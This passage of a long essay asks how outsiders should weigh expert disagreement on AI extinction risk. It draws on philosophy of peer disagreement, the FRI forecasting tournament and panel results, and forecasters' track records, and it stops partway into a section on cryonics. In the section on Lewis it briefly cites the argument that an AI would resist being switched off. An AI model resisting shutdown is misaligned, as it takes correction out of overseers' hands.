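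Hanson is another such critic. According to AI Impacts' summary of his views, he complains that people concerned about AI risk engage too little with those who disagree. He also named evidence that could change his mind, such as examples of single, large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. A critic who names such evidence has clearly thought about the question, even if he is wrong.

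### Which experts make a view contrarian?

Hanson's rule assumes that an outsider can tell which view is contrarian. Muehlhauser found this surprisingly hard. His atheism is contrarian among the general public and among specialists in the existence of God, but not among philosophers, about 73% of whom are atheists, or among physicists and astronomers, 78% of whom were disbelievers in one survey. He admits that choosing which group to count can begin to look arbitrary.

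He expected the long-term effects of AGI to be extremely bad, which put him somewhat at odds with a survey of the 100 most cited AI authors. His impression was that such people knew a lot about current methods but had seldom read or thought much about long-term effects. It would be better to ask experts on the effects of AGI, but no credential identifies them. The most likely candidates, including him, knew the arguments well but had no record of accurate forecasts. He suspected that he was unusually pessimistic even among people who seemed to him to have thought long and hard about the subject.

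Polls of groups that seem similar can also give very different results. Muehlhauser cites two polls, taken two years apart, that asked people at conferences on the foundations of quantum physics when a useful quantum computer would exist. In the earlier poll, 42% said in 10 to 25 years and nobody said in 50 to 100. In the later one, 22% said in 10 to 25 years and 21% said in 50 to 100.

One way round the problem is to ask what a broad group of generally trustworthy people would think if they saw one's evidence. These are people who have succeeded at things most people would accept as signs of good judgement, such as science or business. Muehlhauser liked this idea but saw new difficulties with it, such as guessing what these people would think of evidence they haven't seen. In practice he looks for an obvious and fairly trustworthy group of experts. If there isn't one, he stops trying to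 decide whether his view is contrarian and stays quite uncertain about it.

An estimate of 10% for AI risk is ordinary in one of the groups surveyed and extreme in another, so a listener who hears it called contrarian or mainstream seems to learn little except which group the speaker has in mind. Holden Karnofsky suggested to Muehlhauser that people look for worrying patterns of disagreement instead. People should worry if they are thought wrong by those who generally think as they do and have studied the subject more. They can worry less about disagreeing with specialists in a field that is clearly dysfunctional and has a bad record.

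### How much weight to give an equal

Philosophers study a simpler version of the problem, in which two people who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning reach different conclusions. They call such people epistemic peers. Adam Elga defends the equal-weight view, on which each peer should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own unless they have an independent reason to think the other made a mistake. Finding one's own reasoning convincing doesn't count, because the other person finds theirs convincing too.

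Thomas Kelly thinks it still matters who reasoned well when peers disagree. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 20%. One peer reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. If both move to 50%, the careful peer's estimate ends up no better than the careless one's, and the evidence they started with no longer makes any difference. Kelly thinks the careful peer should move less.

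He is surely right that good reasons don't become worthless when someone disagrees. But the careless peer also feels careful, so the advice is hard for either peer to follow. Elga's view is also difficult to apply to real disputes. He accepts that people who disagree about something as tangled as abortion usually disagree about many connected questions too, and so may not regard each other as peers. LeCun and Yampolskiy are in much the same position, since they disagree about enough connected questions for each to think that the other judges this subject badly. An outsider can't dismiss either of them on those grounds without first taking a side on the connected questions.

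*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) applies the equal weight view to nearly every belief. Lewis holds that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other peer, and should give more weight to people who know more. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who have shared all their evidence about whether a tree is an oak. Adam puts the probability at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees, has no reason to favour either, so he should say 60%. If they had the same disagreement about 10,000 trees, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference than by always leaning towards one of them. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should also say 60%. If Adam then gave extra weight to the shape of the leaves, he would be counting it twice, because he already used it to reach his 80%.

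Averaging two people's estimates works well when they have seen the same evidence. But suppose Adam and Beatrice both started at 50%, and then each learned something the other didn't know. Adam's odds are now 4 to 1 and Beatrice's are 2 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply to give 8 to 3, or about 73%, whereas averaging their probabilities gives 60%. An outsider who averages a machine-learning researcher's estimate with a security specialist's may therefore get the wrong answer, even if both are excellent judges.

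Lewis compares an outsider's judgement to a sundial and the experts' judgement to an atomic clock. Once the outsider has the clock's reading, the sundial adds nothing. His rule is to find the group best placed to answer a question and believe what it believes. If that group is divided, he would have little confidence in any answer.

He warns especially against arguments that seem to settle a matter after an introductory course. A student may learn that a minimum wage must reduce employment, because firms will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than that wage. Economists know that argument, yet a poll of 38 of them found them fairly evenly divided on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers. On AI, "we can just switch it off" and "it will resist being switched off whatever its goal" can both feel decisive to someone who has just heard them, but well-informed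 people on the other side have heard each one many times.

Lewis also asks people who dismiss the experts, "How are you better?" An amateur may share the experts' biases and lack their knowledge. Even if the experts are unfit to judge, another group may be better placed than the critic. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's charge that the experts make snap judgements would then need to consult the people who have examined the case closely, and many of them don't share his degree of confidence either.

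Modesty is harder to apply when there is no obvious group to follow. Someone who asked in the early 1940s whether vastly more powerful explosives were possible would have heard "no" from most explosives experts and "yes" from physicists on the Manhattan Project. To choose well, they had to recognise that the question was more about physics than explosives. Lewis admits that such choices look a lot like judging the arguments. His own estimates depend on them. For instance, he gives theism a probability of about 10%, although most people are theists, because believers don't reach their belief independently of each other.

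Critics also say that modesty is self-defeating. Few philosophers accept a view as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should apparently give it up. Lewis exempts the rule itself, calls this inelegant, and notes that many theories of belief get into trouble when applied to themselves. The exemption is a weakness in his view, but it's a poor reason to ignore what experts think about other questions.

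### When institutions leave errors uncorrected

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, a chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky objects to modesty as a general habit. His example is the Bank of Japan. He had concluded, with some economics bloggers, that the bank's monetary policy was badly wrong, and he believed it had cost Japan trillions of dollars in growth. A modest person would look for reasons the professionals might be right, such as Japan's ageing population or its debt. Yudkowsky calls this kind of argument "modest epistemology" and thinks people should instead ask whether the institution would correct such an error.

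A share price is hard to beat because anyone who spots a mistake in it can make money by trading, and the trading removes the mistake. This is why Lewis's imaginary mother shouldn't expect to get rich by betting against Google's shares. A central bank has no such mechanism. Yudkowsky's book describes three situations in which errors can last:

- The people who make the decision gain little by getting it right, or would lose by it.
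- Somebody has the necessary knowledge, but the people who decide have no reliable way to recognise it.
- Everyone would be better off if they all changed course together, but nobody can gain by changing alone.

Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, finds it plausible that an outsider could be right to reject the expert view where bad incentives stop an institution from adopting sensible policies. For example, a blogger could be right about the Bank of Japan because even insiders who agreed would struggle to act.

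However, if insiders may already agree with the blogger, the blogger isn't overruling everyone who knows the subject. Yudkowsky was siding with some economists against others. His theory gives an outsider a reason to trust a dissenting expert over an official one, and choosing between experts is much easier than working out monetary policy alone.

The example is also disputed. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett argues that Yudkowsky overstated how much Japan gained when the bank changed its policy, though he doesn't claim that the change was a mistake. Other readers thought the book's thesis could hold without the example. They may be right, but Yudkowsky had used the case to show that an outsider can know such things with confidence, so doubt about the facts matters more than it would for a passing illustration.

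In another chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns that his theory is easy to abuse. Sloppy thinkers, he says, will decide that physicists are part of a broken academic system and so know nothing about the Higgs boson. "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it," he writes. Lewis doubts that even careful people can judge well when to reject the experts. In his view, the best contrarians are like venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail.

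People who favour epistemic modesty needn't accept everything in Lewis's essay. When he posted it on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, one reader who wanted the site to feature it worried that people would think Yudkowsky was attacking only this strong version of modesty. Lewis's and Yudkowsky's positions become much closer if the modest person asks which experts have a reason to be right and the immodest person admits to being wrong fairly often.

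Applied to AI, Yudkowsky's theory is better at explaining why worried people don't act than why calm people might be mistaken. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, which is his third situation, and the signatories of July's letter asked for an international framework for much the same reason. But a researcher who answers a survey question about extinction is under no such pressure. To explain a low estimate as an error, a critic has to show that the field doesn't reward people for thinking about the question, or can't recognise a good answer. There is some evidence of the first, since universities long treated the subject as disreputable, but that only weakens the field's opinion as evidence.

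### Credentials or content?

In a 2022 LessWrong argument about what an ordinary reader can do in practice, a commenter called TAG wrote that the smarter people whose views should count on this subject are those with relevant industry experience or academic qualifications. Another commenter pointed out that LeCun and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher worried about the risk, both have impeccable credentials, and that if one is right, the other is badly wrong. Someone can also spend six years on a machine learning doctorate without hearing about AGI risk. Readers should therefore listen to what people say and try to work out whether it is correct.

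TAG answered that experts can be wrong and amateurs right, but that what matters is how likely each is. Disagreement among experts doesn't show that anybody else knows better. Working out from scratch whether a person reasons well is also much harder than looking up their qualifications, and few people have the time. Nearly everyone accepts this when they need a doctor or a lawyer. TAG also suggested that if there is a huge leap from present AI to AGI, nobody has relevant experience, including Yudkowsky.

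Neither TAG nor the other commenter always followed the rule they were defending. The other commenter would "happily" have accepted qualifications as a rule of thumb for people without the time, skill or motivation to work out what is true. TAG had evidently read a good deal of Yudkowsky and judged it on its content, finding much of it unclear.

Participants still disagree about how often a reader who tries to judge the content will succeed. Some cited LessWrong's discussions of Covid as proof that careful amateurs can beat official experts, a claim that depends on the amateurs' track record. Without a track record, readers find it hard to tell whether they can spot what is wrong with an argument or only feel that they have followed it. TAG usefully suggested checking how a writer deals with criticism, since other people's objections may expose a fault that a sympathetic reader would miss.

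### An hour, a month or a career

A reader with only an hour can't judge the case for AI risk and shouldn't try. Hanson and TAG give this reader the best advice: use what an outsider can see. The reader should spend most of the hour finding out which groups disagree and what each was asked. Lewis's rule for divided experts then applies, and the reader should keep a wide range of estimates open. Muehlhauser's warning also helps, because the first survey a search turns up will make one answer look standard.

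A month of study is long enough to choose more carefully which experts to trust, though probably too short to overrule them. Lewis points out that nobody would change their mind about economics because a stranger had studied it for a few months and sided with one school, and that the same applies to one's own few months of study. He also describes a compromise that suits a month's work, in which readers map out the steps of an argument themselves but defer to specialists on how likely each step is. Astronomers who thought that space travel was impossible agreed with the early rocket scientists about the acceleration it needed, but were wrong about whether a rocket could produce it, which was outside their field.

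On AI risk, an outsider might ask machine-learning researchers what training tends to produce, security specialists whether companies could contain a hostile system, and economists how quickly firms would hand over control. Yudkowsky's demand to see the work is most useful here. In a month, a reader can find out which well-known people have answered the main objections to their position and which have only stated it, and can give the second group less weight. Kelly's point also applies. A reader who has found a definite mistake in someone's reasoning has a reason to discount that person, provided others who understand the subject can see the mistake too.

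People who make a career of the question have to form views of their own, because otherwise there would be nothing for anyone else to defer to. A commenter on Lewis's essay describes a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another, each using the same rule:

guess = *D* × (average of earlier guesses) + (1 − *D*) × (own observation)

Here *D* is the amount of deference, from 0 to 1. The more people defer, the more slowly the crowd's average approaches the true weight. The results are unpublished, but the effect can be calculated from the rule. Suppose 100 people guess, their observations are equally good and independent, and the first person has only an observation to go on. With no deference, the average is as accurate as 100 independent observations. At 50% deference it is as accurate as about 42, and at 90% only about 2.3, because the first person's observation then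 makes up roughly two-thirds of the final average.

Deferring still benefits each person individually. At 90% deference, the hundredth person's typical error is about 40% smaller than if they had relied only on their own observation. So deference can be sensible for every member of a field and yet leave them knowing very little as a group.

Lewis's remedy is to keep two numbers, one for how things look "by my lights" and another that takes everyone else's opinion into account. He says researchers should generally believe the second but publish the first, so that others can combine it with their own without counting anyone's opinion twice. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories as hard as he can but says that if he were dictator, he should carry out the consensus policy. AI researchers rarely say which number they are giving, so when Hinton or a survey respondent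 says 10%, a listener usually can't tell whether it is based only on that person's own reading of the evidence or also on what their colleagues think.

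## How have experts, forecasters and outsiders done when they could be scored?

Researchers have scored groups of experts, superforecasters and outsiders on smaller questions about AI, such as when a system would pass a test or how much money AI companies would earn. Neither Hinton nor LeCun has a record of a few hundred dated forecasts about AI, which would let a listener compare their results without having to judge their arguments.

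### What the early predictions showed

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, was an early attempt to judge AI predictions in bulk. It examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them decades old. The predicted dates varied widely, but the most common choice was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The paper also reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts, and like those of past predictions that had already failed.

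Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. Katja Grace of AI Impacts found the mistake in 2016, and they agreed with her. They had read the column as showing who was an expert, but it recorded how each person had arrived at a date, with "expert authority" as one possible answer. An expert who used a model could therefore be counted as a non-expert. When AI Impacts sorted the same predictions by occupation, researchers working on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The AGI researchers may have known more, or people who expected AGI soon may have been more likely to work on it.

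The correction removes one reason to think that experts' dates are no better than a layperson's, but it doesn't show that the experts' dates are better. The wide disagreement and the failed dates remain. Old predictions are also hard to score, because most people named a single year without saying how sure they were, and people who thought the question unanswerable named none.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

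A tournament avoids those problems by asking everyone the same questions and requiring probabilities. The FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Its report lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online summary, lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts typically studied threats such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war at universities, research labs or think tanks.

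Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. In the next stage, described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for another round of argument and revision. In the last stage, participants read another team's written case before giving their final forecasts.

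Organisers can reward accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years, but they can't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction. The FRI therefore tried giving bonuses for writing explanations that persuaded others and for "intersubjective" accuracy, which means correctly predicting what the other participants would forecast.

The table shows median estimates for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left. Domain experts are specialists answering questions about their own field.

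| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice the chance they gave AI, but thought AI far more likely to cause extinction. People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear war. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in how dangerous people think the world is in general, which knowing more about machine learning would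 not settle.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that specialists who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to strange conclusions. That could have raised the experts' estimates. Even so, their 3% estimate for extinction is below the medians in the AI Impacts surveys, which also counted permanent disempowerment.

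Estimates of very small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate FRI survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An FRI employee thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a far smaller effect could account for an eightfold gap if it affected one group more than the other.

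### Four months of argument

Hardly any participants changed their minds, even among the most active. This is odd if they regarded each other as peers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially when no result was likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

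The first of those findings can be explained innocently, because someone who expects AI to be manageable until it becomes much more capable would also give ordinary short-term forecasts and frightening long-term ones. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to excuse. It suggests that the worried participants underestimated how unusual their view was, though it doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

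Some participants blamed the format, which made them argue in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous users. One, who had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, recalled that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another thought that the strong team identities made people stubborn, and a third had wanted to set up calls. Better conversation might have helped a little, but the 22 people in the FRI's later adversarial collaboration had much more of it and barely changed their minds either.

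Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, but this isn't evidence that the lower estimates are right. People tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own view is close to the group's median has an advantage at guessing it. In a group of mostly worried people, the worried would probably have had that advantage.

### The first 38 answers

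By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which it published that September, summarises the results. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

| Result by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
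|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who started out undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should now lean towards the experts, at odds of perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results were independent. All four depended on language models improving faster than most people expected, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

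On the climate technology questions, by contrast, both superforecasters and domain experts overestimated progress, and the domain experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts.

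In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. The AI specialists may have understood something that the superforecasters missed, or specialists may just tend to be optimistic about their own field, which happened to make the AI specialists more accurate this time. Four results are too few to tell which explanation is right.

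Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. This gives readers who distrust both groups a reason to be cautious about relying on their own guesses.

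Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

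The FRI also looked at whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run, but the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-range risk were all close to zero. With only 38 questions and such similar scores, the study could easily have missed a modest link. Still, the tournament doesn't show that good forecasters are either calm or alarmed about AI.

Other contests don't settle this either. One commenter on the tournament noticed that several of the best performers in the writer Scott Alexander's forecasting contest gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that these were a handful of cases, which people already worried about AI risk were more likely to notice.

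### Forecasts that events overtook

In June 2025, the FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey that collects forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to most questions about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. Where they differed, experts tended to expect more progress. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists did not differ systematically from each other. The choice of experts therefore matters less to an outsider who wants a forecast of AI progress than to one who wants an estimate of extinction risk.

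Some of these experts' forecasts soon proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent results like this suggest the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

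A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five was only two more than they had solved together. The experts' 14% forecast amounts to about two problems. They were clearly too cautious, but they were off by about three problems, which is a less dramatic error than "five years late" suggests.

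Other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days each. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier by September 2026. In biosecurity, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that in early 2025 AI crossed a critical threshold that most experts didn't expect it to reach until 2030.

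In April and May 2026 the FRI asked experts and superforecasters to forecast AI "time horizons", which the research organisation METR uses to measure AI on software tasks. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert needs. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

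Panellists have revised their views slightly in the direction of these surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the forecasts that 264 of them made in mid-2025 with those they made nine months later. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI more in the tournament, raised their average more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

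The panel still expects AGI much later than the heads of AI companies do. The FRI used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A typical expert therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40% (50% of 80%).

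These experts have underestimated the speed of AI progress before, so it is reasonable to move their forecasts for the next programming test earlier. It is much less clear how far to move a forecast date in 2050, because passing a benchmark years early doesn't show how long the remaining obstacles will take to overcome.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also made mistakes in reporting the panel's views. Its first paper said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of panellists would choose that description in 2030. A person could be sure that progress would not be rapid and still expect a fifth of the panel to say it had been. The institute corrected the paper after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

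### Forecasts that expected too much

Not everyone has underestimated AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked 421 people about the coming year. The survey's organisers had recruited most of them through social media and a newsletter, and most were early in their careers. Half expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. A sceptic would expect such a group to overestimate progress.

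| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
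| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

They did well on the whole. Their clearest overestimate was of public concern, which they put at about three times its real level. They also predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than were achieved, but flaws in the test may be the reason. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set, which is more than enough to explain the shortfall.

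The forecasters underestimated revenue most. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the threefold growth some of them assumed would have produced only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she too had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue. She noted that this contradicted the usual belief that forecasters underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate usefulness.

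In a year of forecasts, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. The second group's slight advantage could have been chance. The results therefore gave an outsider no reason to prefer either group, even though the two might have been expected to differ on these forecasts.

Adoption can fall short of forecasts even when the technology works. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would clearly outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists, who do much more than read scans. LeCun, by contrast, underestimated AI. In a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he argued that no model trained only on text would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models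 were soon answering such questions correctly.

### Yudkowsky's record

One bad forecast each is little evidence about Hinton's or LeCun's judgement, since anyone who talks about the future for long enough will make mistakes that a critic can cite. The best-known attempt to judge a self-taught outsider has the same problem. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that people were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster because of who he was. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's record of dramatic predictions about technology was mixed at best.

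Two of Garfinkel's examples are fairly clear failures. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by about 2008 or 2010. A third is harder to score. In debates with Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a small group might make a sudden leap in AI without enormous computing power. Progress since then has been more gradual and has needed huge amounts of computing power, but a sudden leap could still happen.

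Critics complained that Garfinkel had selected Yudkowsky's failures and left out his successes, and that the oldest failures dated from when Yudkowsky was very young and held views he had since rejected. At least one later forecast counts in Yudkowsky's favour. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded that Yudkowsky gave more than a 16% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Christiano gave less than 8%. Yudkowsky's figure was also well above the 8.6% and 2.3% that the tournament's experts and superforecasters gave, though the tournament's question was worded differently.

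Garfinkel later said that some of the disagreement might be about the post's intended audience. He wrote it for people who had read a little about AI risk and would not form strong views of their own. They would rely on cues about whom to trust anyway, so he thought they should have some of the less flattering ones.

That is a fair defence of publishing the examples. Two confident failures are enough to show that Yudkowsky can be very sure of a dramatic prediction and wrong, which matters because he is now making another dramatic claim with great confidence. But because the examples were selected, they can't show how often he is right, or whether he does worse than professors who were never asked for dates. To find out, someone would have to collect all his dated predictions, good and bad, and score other people on the same questions.

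### Did LessWrong beat the health agencies?

LessWrong users who cite Covid as a win for careful amateurs have some examples. In February 2020, users were urging each other to prepare. At the end of that month the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, didn't recommend cloth face coverings for the general public until early April. In late March the World Health Organization wrongly announced that the virus was not airborne.

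But these are the cases people remember. A forum has many users and an agency has one official position, so the forum has far more chances to be right about something. Suppose 200 users make different predictions that contradict official advice, each with a 5% chance of being right. About ten will be right by luck, and a list of those ten could look impressive a year later.

A fair comparison would first fix the dates and questions, then record everything the users and the agencies said about them. It would include the users' false alarms, the treatments they wrongly favoured and their guesses at the death toll, as well as the agencies' many correct but forgettable statements. Nobody seems to have compiled such a record. The comparison would also have to separate forecasts from advice, because officials who discouraged people from buying masks were partly trying to keep them for hospital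 staff.

If LessWrong did win, it may simply have been because cases were growing exponentially in early 2020, and anyone who extended the line could see trouble coming within weeks. Extending the trend also beat most forecasters in the FRI's tournament. People who did the same with AI's test scores would have been less surprised by the last few years, but catastrophes caused by AI have no trend line to extend.

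### From capabilities to catastrophe

Being right about AI's progress only partly supports a person's view of catastrophe, because nearly all the scored questions are about how soon very capable AI will arrive, not what happens if it does.

Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. If the increase was not much more than fourfold, it took them from 0.38% to about 1.5%, which is half the experts' 3%, and the experts would presumably have raised their own figure under the same assumption. Superforecasters could therefore admit that they had badly underestimated AI and still be much less worried than the experts.

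Nearer events may not show which side has better judgement either, because the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and participants disagreed on a few of them. For example, experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would by then affirm that AGI exists. The outcome will be some evidence of who judged the pace of AI better, but little evidence of whether AGI is deadly.

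Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence for the optimists. The superforecasters' median forecast implies a 99.62% chance of surviving until 2100 and the experts' implies 97%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.03 (99.62 divided by 97). Even between the risk forecasts of 20% and 0.12% in the adversarial collaboration, the ratio would be about 1.25.

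Surviving to 2100 would be strong evidence only against people who were nearly certain of extinction. If someone had put the chance of extinction by then at 99%, survival would favour the superforecasters' estimate over theirs by about 100 to 1. But survival would reveal little about whether a 10% forecast had been too high or too low, because it was likely whether the real risk was 1% or 30%.

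## Does the same standard work for cryonics?

Cryonics raises many of the same problems as AI risk on a much smaller scale. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports that cryonics providers store several hundred people at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine will revive them, and that thousands more have signed up. Nobody has yet been revived, so no expert has a record of being right about whether revival will work. As with AI risk, the question also crosses several fields. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who disagreed sharply about deference on AI, both take cryonics seriously.

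The claim at issue is only that revival might one day be possible. Andrew McKenzie, who works for a non-profit that preserves brains, argues in *How likely is brain preservation to work?* that only the future can show whether preservation works. For now, the useful question is how likely it is to work.

### What would have to go right

*Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which a team starts work the moment the patient's heart stops. It restarts the circulation, cools the body to just above freezing, adds medical-grade antifreeze and then lowers the temperature to −196 °C. The antifreeze is meant to prevent ice, which damages cells. With enough of it, tissue below about −130 °C turns into a glass, a process called vitrification. Another method uses aldehydes, chemicals that link the brain's proteins together and stop them decaying. *Organ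 donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* notes that providers can combine the two methods.

At least five things then have to go right.

1. The preservation has to be good enough. Cryobiologists, who study living tissue at low temperatures, know most about this.
2. The preserved brain has to contain the information that makes up the person's memory and personality. This is a question for neuroscientists.
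3. The storage has to last. The oldest provider has operated for 53 years, but revival might take centuries. Lawyers and historians know something about why institutions fail, though none of them has seen one do this job for that long.
4. Someone has to find a way to repair the brain, or to scan it and build a whole brain emulation, a digital copy that behaves as the original did. Nobody has a record of forecasting such technology.
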